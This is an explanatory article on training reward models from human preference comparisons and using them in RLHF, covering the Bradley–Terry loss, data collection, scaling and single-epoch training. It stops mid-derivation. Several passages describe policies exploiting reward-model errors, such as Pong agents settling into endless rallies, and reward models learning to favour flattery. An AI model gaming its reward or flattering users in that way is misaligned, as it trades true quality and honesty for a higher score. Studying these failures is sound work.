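# Training a reward model on human preference pairs and using it to optimise a language model

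## What a reward model is and what it is used for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how good people would judge the answer to be. It learns from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. After many thousands of these comparisons, the network gives higher scores to the kind of answer people pick. Chatbot developers use the scores to train language models, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known in 2022 with the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

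In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that highly rated actions become more likely. In RLHF, the program is a language model, called the policy, and its action is an answer. A game of chess is easy to rate because it ends in a win, a loss or a draw. An answer to a request such as "explain this contract to my mother" has no comparable outcome, so the reward model provides the rating.

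### Why people compare answers

A reward can also be written by hand as a formula, but many goals are hard to express that way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer would have to express the goal in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the designer wanted. Text has the same problem. Researchers on summarisation long relied on ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with human judgements on pairs of summaries. ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary the judges preferred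 about 57% of the time when both came from ordinary supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback.

People can also write example answers for the language model to imitate, and training still starts this way. But a person can often recognise good work without being able to produce it, and writing an answer takes longer than judging one.

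Judges could instead give each answer a mark. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that comparisons were almost as useful as marks in tests on synthetic tasks, and that people in early experiments found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Christiano and colleagues' judges had the same difficulty. Christiano and colleagues also tested marks with a simulated judge that reported the exact true reward of each clip of behaviour. Comparisons still worked much better on simulated robotics tasks, probably because true rewards vary widely in size and are hard to predict directly. On Atari video games, neither method was consistently better. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people make them more consistently, though they also have a statistical advantage on some tasks.

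Developers use a reward model because paying people to judge everything the policy writes would cost too much. Ziegler and colleagues had their policy write two million pieces of text during training, but paid for only 5,000 human judgements in their smaller experiments and 60,000 in their larger ones.

### From simulated robots to text

Before 2017, researchers had trained agents on human ratings only in much simpler settings. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip looked better. With 700 of these choices, their method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. They also trained a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula, using about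 900 choices made in less than an hour.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers chose the best of four texts rather than the better of two. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well, as the trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick test of accuracy, which would have taught the reward model to favour it.

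Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their labellers and switching to pairwise comparisons. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written originals 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. Summarisation is a narrow task, though, and researchers did not extend the method to general requests until two years later.

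### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method became standard. OpenAI began with GPT-3, which could continue a text but had no particular tendency to do what a user asked.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, becoming the SFT model. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others submitted by OpenAI's customers.

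The second stage trained the reward model using about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, which gave between six and 36 pairs to compare. To build the reward model, the team took an SFT model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and had the network output a single number instead. Starting from an SFT model matters because grading an answer requires the ability to process language, which that model already has. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved computing power and training at the larger size could be unstable.

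In the third stage, the policy started as a copy of the SFT model and wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, none of which had human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's weights in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. The second and third stages can be repeated with new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from SFT models.

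The effect was large enough that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters.

In the third stage, the reward model mainly supplies the reward for each finished answer. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. also used its weights to initialise the critic, a network that predicts, at each token of an unfinished answer, the total reward still to come.

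### From choices to scores

Judges disagree with one another. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so any account of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p$, a positive number, and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ may be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes

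$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the scores is thus the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first answer. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the probability that one player beats the other.

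Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a pair in which the judge preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model gives a 69% probability that a judge prefers the first answer. If the judge does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the judge prefers the second answer, to which the model gave a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17. Training changes the scores in the direction that lowers the loss, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the answer the judge rejected. That is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change the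 network more, even when those labels are mistakes. For comparison, a network that scores both answers equally has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693, on every pair.

Adding 10 to both scores gives 11.2 and 10.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The added constant could even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the loss, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. Doubling both scores, however, doubles the difference to 1.6 and raises the probability to 0.83. Developers remove the arbitrary constant before they use the scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

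The Bradley–Terry model is a convenient approximation of human judgement that fails in some predictable ways. It implies that judges almost never err when the gap in quality is very wide, but real judges sometimes make mistakes even then. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. A single score per answer also cannot represent circular preferences. If most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three results. The scores also don't show why judges disagree. If 69 judges in 100 choose the shorter answer because they like brevity, and the other 31 choose the longer one because they want the detail, the best-fitting gap in scores is 0.8, which doesn't show that there are two groups with different preferences.

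### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Two different things go wrong with reward models, and their names are easily confused.

Overfitting happens while the reward model is being trained. After the first epoch (one full pass over the comparisons), and sometimes during it, the network can begin to fit quirks of the particular examples, so that it predicts the training comparisons better and new ones worse. Developers can detect this before any policy exists by keeping some comparisons out of training and checking how often the network predicts them correctly.

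Over-optimisation comes later, when the policy is trained to increase the score. Every reward model has errors, and if an error makes it score some type of answer too highly, training leads the policy to produce more of that type. Past a certain point the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, as Stiennon and colleagues found when they had people judge summaries from increasingly optimised policies.

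A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons, the test for overfitting, and still mislead the policy badly. Those comparisons usually come from the same models as the training comparisons, while the policy moves towards answers that are rare in both sets. In an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game Pong, a simulated judge labelled every comparison correctly, but the reward model was trained only on clips from the beginning of the agent's training. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies, because the comparisons did not cover the kind of play they later arrived at.

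To discuss over-optimisation one needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the policy $\pi$ and the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

To calculate the divergence, we sample answers from the policy, take the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. A policy identical to its starting model has a divergence of zero. If the policy always gives one answer that the starting model gave one time in a hundred, the divergence is $\log 100$, about 4.6 nats. Training normally includes a penalty on the divergence, so that the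 policy stays near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

Best-of-N sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without changing the policy's weights. The language model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger selection, so the method is useful for testing a score. Stiennon and colleagues used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, and found that selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a substantially lower level of quality.

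### Where preference reward models are used now

The later training of language models now includes more than the three stages of InstructGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or runs unit tests on code. Where such a check exists, it is attractive because it does not depend on predicting a judge's taste. Automatic checks of this kind cannot measure the tone of a letter or the clarity of an explanation, and preferences remain the main source of reward for such qualities.

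DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, was trained with both verifiable rewards and preference reward models. According to Lambert, its developers first fine-tuned the base model on more than 100,000 heavily filtered samples of reasoning written by an earlier experimental model. They then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with automatic checks as the reward. After another round of supervised fine-tuning, a final stage mixed verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference reward models for general requests. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained in much the same way. In these systems the preference reward model is used at the end of training rather than as its central part, to refine a model that has acquired much of its reasoning ability by other means.

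Other methods learn from preference pairs without a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, which adjusts the policy directly on the pairs and has fewer components. Developers of open models adopted it widely from late that year. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still outperforms the simpler methods, but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify. A separate reward model can score answers the policy has just written, whereas basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, which requires a score separate from the policy.

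A language model can also judge which of two answers is better, using written instructions on how to compare them. This is cheaper than collecting human choices, but according to Lambert, such judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on reward model benchmarks.

Less is known about training in 2026. Several recent models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Moonshot's Kimi K3, were made by training separate specialist models for different domains, largely by reinforcement learning, and then training a single model to reproduce all their skills. Lambert's outline of this method has no separate preference stage, so a laboratory that uses a preference reward model presumably does so when training one or more of the specialists. He also notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell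 how much of the reward in systems such as ChatGPT and Claude still comes from human comparisons.

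## Collecting comparisons and deciding how many are needed

A team that trains its own reward model has to find prompts, generate answers and pay someone to judge them. Its choices at each step affect how useful each comparison is, so the size of a dataset alone is a poor measure of its quality.

### Where prompts and answers come from

OpenAI started InstructGPT without enough suitable prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote instructions. Its contractors wrote the first ones, sometimes freely and sometimes to match uses that customers had described when they joined the waiting list. Once an early InstructGPT model was available on OpenAI's public test page, customers' requests became the main source, supplying 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts in the reward model's training set.

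Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening, took at most 200 from any one user and filtered out personal details. They also put each user's prompts in either the training set or the held-out set, never both, because near-copies of training prompts in the held-out set can make the measured accuracy too high. Almost half of the users' requests asked for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Only 3.5% asked the model to classify something, a task that academic datasets favoured because programs can mark it easily.

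The answers should come from the policy itself or a closely related model, since a reward model is most reliable on answers like those compared in its training data. In his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert treats this as an important assumption of the whole process, though he concedes that the need for it is not well documented.

Because the policy changes as it trains, researchers need to keep collecting comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues added theirs in batches. The early batches mostly paired a supervised model's summary with a human-written one or with another supervised summary. Later batches added summaries chosen by best-of-N selection and summaries from PPO policies, and in more than 8,000 of the final comparisons both summaries came from the same PPO policy. The team chose these sources as they went along and thought a simpler scheme would probably have worked too.

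Meta did the same on a larger scale for Llama 2, its open chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between answers from two variants of the model (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Lambert counts 14 stages in Meta's data collection.

Some pairs need no judge. For a mathematics problem, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Lambert also gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer generates one poem from the full request and another from the request without the letter requirement. Both poems go into the dataset under the full request, with the first as the preferred answer.

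### What the judges do

Stiennon and colleagues had judges write down what they took each summary to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. The judges then recorded their choice on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. They were paid by the hour, not by the comparison. To measure agreement between judges, the researchers drew 10–20% of each judge's questions from a shared pool.

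The InstructGPT contractors rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs before training.

Written instructions determine which response counts as better when two criteria conflict. When InstructGPT's contractors labelled training data, their instructions ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, OpenAI reversed the order. A contractor could therefore have labelled the same pair one way for training and the other way for testing. A reward model learns the rule its labellers worked under, and more data collected under that rule won't correct it.

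Developers use different scales to record how strongly annotators prefer one response over another. A five-point scale allows a tie, while the eight-point scale that Anthropic used in 2022 has no midpoint, so annotators must choose. Meta's annotators chose among four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". Most developers reduce these ratings to a win or loss for training.

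When comparisons are collected during a conversation, the exchange normally continues from the answer the judge chose, so the same person writes the prompts and judges the answers. Lambert relays a question from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether different people should do these two jobs. Someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and the reward model would then learn to favour flattery.

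### When AI judges replace people

Lambert describes a small contract for human comparisons in which a data company delivers weekly batches over six weeks for about $500,000. The buyer uses the early weeks for calibration and expects to discard a larger share of that data than of later data. Many teams new to the method therefore use a language model as the judge or take an existing reward model.

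Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how much this substitution harms the reward model, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with a reward model trained on a small, checked dataset and added pairs from public collections, filtered in different ways. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score on public tests of reward models by 0.1 points, which may be no more than chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar pairs labelled by people improved the score by 0.9 points over filtering without them.

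A further experiment suggests that much of the human advantage came from the guidance and tools the annotators were given. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. That gain is too small to mean much, because the three sets of pairs in this experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone relabelled them. When annotators also had notes on what a good answer to the particular prompt would need, the score reached 72.1. Under the full procedure, which added search engines and AI assistants, it reached 74.2. The annotators had to make the final decision themselves, but the "human" labels produced this way still depend partly on machines.

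In the company's full procedure, people label a small set of pairs and AI judges label most of the training data. The human-labelled set is used to test the reward model and to give the AI judges examples. After each of eight rounds, a program fetches unlabelled pairs similar to the human-labelled ones for the AI judges to label, taking more where the reward model is weaker. It fetches eight for each human-labelled pair the reward model got wrong. If the reward model gave the correct choice a probability $p$ above one half, the program fetches $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a pair predicted with 90% confidence brings in only one more.

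### How large published datasets are

The datasets in the table range from about 7,000 comparisons to tens of millions. The Anthropic figures come from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and cover only the first round of collection. In 2024, Nvidia released HelpSteer2, Skywork AI released the first Skywork-Reward set, and the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, an open language model, with its preference data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, used votes from the StackExchange forums instead of paid judges. They sampled two replies to each question and counted the one with more net votes as preferred.

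| Dataset | Size | Unit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 | pairs | trained contractors |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues), 2022 | 33,207 | prompts, with 4–9 ranked answers each | screened contractors |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | about 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness | pairs | crowdworkers |
| Llama 2, 2023 | about 1.4 million | pairs | paid annotators |
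| HelpSteer2, 2024 | about 7,000 | pairs | trained annotators, several per answer |
| Skywork-Reward, 2024 | 80,000 | pairs | people and AI, from existing public sets |
| Tülu 3 mix, 2024 | about 270,000 | pairs | AI |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu and colleagues), 2025 | 40 million collected, 26 million kept | pairs | AI guided by human labels |
| WorldPM (Wang and colleagues), 2025 | about 15 million | pairs | votes of forum users |

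The size of a comparison dataset depends heavily on whether it is counted in prompts or pairs. At six to 36 pairs per prompt, the InstructGPT set contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. Many of these pairs overlap, so the 36 pairs formed from nine answers to one prompt give a reward model less information than 36 pairs drawn from different prompts.

### How accuracy grows with data

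Stiennon and colleagues measured the benefit of more comparisons by training reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, therefore gained a little over three points. At the same rate, another five points would require about 23 times as much data, or 1.5 million comparisons. A larger model was the cheaper way to improve accuracy, at least for a team whose main expense was labels.

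Meta collected more than a million human comparisons. Touvron and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy was still rising with both data and model size when the data ran out, which suggests that the model could have learned more from additional comparisons. They measured accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same judges who supplied the training data.

Wang and colleagues tested reward models on other people's comparisons. They trained models of between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on their forum votes and measured the loss on 12 outside test sets as training went on. The results depended on what decided the preference:

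- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as a fluent reply that contains a factual error or drifts off the question, models of every size improved steadily. The loss followed a power law, falling by a roughly constant proportion with each doubling of the data.
- On tests with a verifiable answer, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest did not improve on any.
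- On tests of general taste, the loss soon stopped falling, and on some it rose. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors compare two models' answers), HelpSteer2's expert labels and judgements by GPT-4.

One explanation is length. Forum users tend to vote for longer replies, and early in training the model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer reply had won but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data it improved on the second group and relied less on length. This made it a better judge of forum replies, but it agreed less with judges who like long answers. Once the researchers corrected the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more data still did not improve the results. The correction also hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, so length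 cannot be the whole reason.

The flat curves are more likely due to a mismatch between groups of judges than to a general limit on learning taste. Accuracy on held-out votes from the forum kept rising with more data and larger models. The additional votes taught the model more about what forum users prefer, but this evidently didn't help it predict what Chatbot Arena visitors would choose.

Using an early version of their dataset, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs with their original labels did not improve on their initial reward model. With filtered and relabelled pairs, the average score kept rising as they added more. After training on only 290,000 pairs, their 8-billion-parameter model already scored higher than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

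Their models also did well on Chatbot Arena votes, where the forum data had not helped. The best earlier open reward models chose the winning answer about 64% of the time, and a new 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama did so 77% of the time. Another model of the same size, trained on the same pairs but built on Alibaba's Qwen, reached only 71%, so the data cannot account for all of the gain.

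Training a reward model on a large, cheap dataset first can still improve the results of training on a small, carefully collected one. When Wang and colleagues trained on forum votes before HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons, their largest model's accuracy on one coding test rose from 61% to 69%. The same first stage added only about one percentage point when the final dataset had 800,000 comparisons. Cohere also trained the reward model for Command A (2025) in two stages, first on about 4 million comparisons and then on about 350,000 of higher quality.

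### How disagreement limits accuracy

Stiennon and colleagues found that their summarisation judges agreed with each other 72% of the time, almost the same as the 72.6% in the InstructGPT project. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled judges on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best judges on the easiest. Since the test labels come from the same judges, even a perfect reward model's predictions would differ from many of the labels.

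The highest accuracy it could reach depends on how the disagreement is spread. Suppose a share $q$ of judges prefers the more popular answer in every pair. Two judges picked at random then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Setting this to 0.726 gives a $q$ of about 0.84, so a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single judge's label 84% of the time. At the other extreme, judges might be unanimous on 45% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement and the highest possible accuracy would then both be 72.6%. The real limit for InstructGPT's reward model lies between 72.6% and 84%. Ouyang and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.4% on the labellers who supplied the training comparisons and 69.6% on labellers whose comparisons they left out of training. Both are much closer to that limit than to 100%.

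Collecting several votes on each pair makes the labels more reliable. In the summarisation project, the majority of three judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single judge. But three votes cost three times as much as one, and the same money would buy three times as many comparisons with one vote each, which would add about 1.7 points of accuracy by the trend above. Stiennon and colleagues usually chose more comparisons. Repeated votes make more sense for the held-out set, which is smaller and is needed to detect differences of a point or two.

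### Filtering, margins and soft labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding labels that were probably wrong generally made the reward model less accurate. The model learned less from low-confidence labels than from high-confidence ones, but it still did better with them than without. Leaving out the judges who agreed least with the others didn't help either. The researchers did restrict the validation set to high-confidence labels when choosing between reward models, to get a clean measurement.

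Liu and colleagues gained a great deal from filtering, probably because their labels were much worse to begin with. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their own judges for a single task, whereas the Skywork pool came from more than 40 public sources, many of them labelled by machines. The Skywork filter kept a pair if the current reward model agreed with its label and sent it to the AI judges if not. Deleting every disagreement without this second check would also have removed the correct labels that the reward model could learn most from. The researchers rejected 14 million of the 40 million pairs. When they reversed the labels of the rejected pairs and trained on those too, the average score of their best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels must therefore have been wrong.

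Another approach is to filter comparisons by how strongly annotators preferred one answer. Touvron and colleagues' helpfulness model predicted about 81% of the choices that annotators had marked "significantly better" but only 55% of those marked "negligibly better or unsure", which is close to chance. Removing the close pairs would make the dataset cleaner but less like the comparisons the reward model has to make. As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and Stiennon and colleagues' judges agreed least when comparing two summaries from the same PPO policy.

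Meta kept the close pairs and used the strength of the preference in the loss. It subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the scores:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

The margin was zero for the weakest preferences and rose in equal steps to 1, or to 3 in another version, for the strongest. If the preferred answer in a pair scores 0.8 higher, the loss without a margin is 0.37 and training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.31. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.80 and the strength is 0.55, so training pushes harder to widen the same gap. Meta found that the margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs whose answers were clearly different.

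Soft labels deal with the opposite end of the scale. Instead of a win or a loss, each pair has a target $t$, the share of judges who preferred the first answer, and the loss becomes

$$L = -t\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. This loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals $t$. If two judges out of three chose the first answer, the best gap is 0.69, and any wider gap raises the loss. With an ordinary label, a wider gap always lowers it, even when the judge was nearly undecided. Soft labels can also represent a tie, with a target of one half, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. They require several votes per pair or a trustworthy scale of confidence, which many datasets lack.

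### Choosing a size

The number of comparisons a team needs depends on the task, the judges and the size of the model, so a team can't take it from a published figure. A team that already has some data can find out how many it needs by training three reward models, on a quarter, a half and all of the data, and testing them on the same held-out comparisons. Each step doubles the data, so if accuracy follows the pattern Stiennon and colleagues found, it will rise by about the same amount each time.

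The three runs have to differ only in the amount of data. The smaller sets should keep the same mix of sources and leave out whole prompts, since removing individual pairs would leave the same prompts in the data. Each run also needs its own complete learning-rate schedule. A checkpoint from halfway through the full run can't replace a separate run, because the learning rate normally falls towards the end and the checkpoint would miss the benefit of that.

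Suppose the three accuracies are 66.8%, 67.9% and 69.0%. Accuracy rises by 1.1 points with each doubling of the data, so another doubling should bring it to about 70%. The team would have to buy as many comparisons as it already owns, and can decide whether a point of accuracy is worth the price. The amount of data also affects how far a policy can safely optimise the score, so accuracy is only part of the benefit.

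Differences this small are easy to misread. With 5,000 held-out comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points, more than half the gain from a doubling. With 20,000, the error falls to about 0.3. Testing all three models on the same comparisons helps, because an unusually hard set lowers all three results together. Repeating each run with a different random order shows how much accuracy varies from run to run.

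If the accuracies are 67.5%, 68.8% and 69.0%, more of the same data will probably add little. The team should then train a larger model on the full set, because a small one may be unable to use the data it has. It should also have a few hundred pairs judged twice to see how close the reward model is to the limit that disagreement between judgements sets on its accuracy. Finally, it should calculate the slope separately for each kind of request, since accuracy may still be rising for some kinds when the average is flat. If accuracy has levelled off on tone but not on factual errors, the next batch should consist mainly of prompts where the better answer depends on the facts.

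## Training for one epoch and what further epochs do

Since InstructGPT, teams have usually trained reward models on their comparisons for a single epoch, even though every label costs money. In the same project, Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs. But a comparison contains much less information than a written answer. It records one choice by one judge, and a network with billions of weights can memorise that choice without learning anything that helps with other answers.

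### A run from start to finish

InstructGPT's reward model is a good example because Ouyang and colleagues published most of its settings. For the final version, they started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly of reading and reasoning questions. They chose this starting point mainly for historical reasons, and got similar results when they started from the SFT model or from GPT-3 itself.

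The starting point seems to matter more for recent models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built reward models from different versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, training them on the same preference data. Their test mostly measured how often each model picked the correct answer out of four. The best reward model built on the plain pretrained version scored 64.9, and the best built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. Developers put far more work into instruction tuning now than in 2022, which may be why it helps so much.

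The small layer that replaces the language model's final layer is called a head. It computes the score as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here $h$ is the list of several thousand numbers that represents the last token, $w$ holds one weight for each number, and $b$ is a constant. The score comes from the last token because, in a model of this type, only the last token's representation can depend on the entire prompt and answer.

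For each comparison, the network scores each answer separately, together with the prompt. Training on the Bradley–Terry loss then changes all the network's weights, not only the head's. The new head starts with arbitrary weights, so the first scores mean little, and the initial average loss is usually near 0.693, its value when both scores are equal.

The size of each change depends on the learning rate, which falls as the run goes on. InstructGPT used a cosine schedule:

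$$\eta_s = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi s}{S}\right),$$

where $s$ is the number of updates so far and $S$ is the planned total. The rate began at $9\times10^{-6}$ and ended at a tenth of that. Halfway through it was about $5\times10^{-6}$, and three quarters of the way through about $2\times10^{-6}$. Large early steps teach the network the task, and small late steps keep the last few batches from having too much influence on the final weights. The team has to fix $S$ before the run starts, which complicates any later comparison between one epoch and two.

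The training set had 33,207 prompts and each update used 64, so the single epoch took about 519 updates. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but that with more than one epoch the network quickly overfitted and its loss on held-out comparisons clearly got worse.

### Why all the answers to a prompt go into one batch

Each InstructGPT ranking of $K$ answers gave $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. With nine answers, that makes 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through them.

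When a labeller ranks nine answers to a prompt, each answer appears in eight comparisons, and shuffling the pairs spreads these across the epoch. The top-ranked answer wins all eight, so by the later ones the network can lower its loss by recognising the text as a winner, without learning what makes it good. One shuffled epoch therefore repeats data much as several ordinary epochs would.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average their losses:

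$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l\big).$$

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, with $w$ the higher-ranked answer and $l$ the lower. Each answer now affects only one update per epoch, and that update reflects all eight of its comparisons. If all nine scores start equal, each pair pushes the winner up by $\tfrac12$ and the loser down by $\tfrac12$, before the division by 36. The top answer has eight wins and moves up by $8\times\tfrac12/36$, or 0.11. The fifth has four wins and four losses, so it does not move, and the last moves down by 0.11.

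Grouping also saves computing power, because the network scores each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs. Processing the pairs separately would take 72 scorings, two for each pair. A batch of 64 prompts holds up to 576 answers and 2,304 comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues report that validation accuracy and loss improved greatly with grouping, though they give no figures. The comparison with shuffling doesn't fully isolate the effect of repeating answers, because grouping also changes the weight of each prompt. In a shuffled pool, a prompt with nine answers supplies six times as many pairs as one with four, whereas the average above gives the two prompts equal weight. Still, the pairs and their labels were the same in both versions, so the result is good evidence that repeating an answer can do harm even when no pair is repeated.

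Many recent datasets have only one pair per prompt, which avoids the problem of repeating answers within an epoch. The problem returns when a developer builds several pairs from one set of ranked answers, or merges public collections that contain the same conversations. The network then processes some answers many times, even though the training log shows only one epoch.

### What happens when the network trains on a label twice

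If 70% of judges would prefer answer A to answer B, the best score gap between the two answers is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Training on labels from many judges would settle at this gap.

Most datasets have only one label per pair. If that label favours A, no other label favours B to balance it, so training widens the gap between their rewards every time the pair comes up.

Minority votes, the labels that go against what most judges prefer, do little harm on the first pass. Each pair is new to the network, so it can predict the label only from patterns it learned on other pairs, and the labels on many similar pairs include minority votes as well as majority ones. By the second pass, the network has already adjusted to these texts and labels, so it can lower the loss by memorising them. The labels it still gets wrong cause the largest changes, and if it has correctly learned what most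 judges prefer, those labels are the minority votes.

To see what this costs, suppose the model puts A ahead of B by a gap of $\Delta$ and new judges then compare the two answers. The expected loss is

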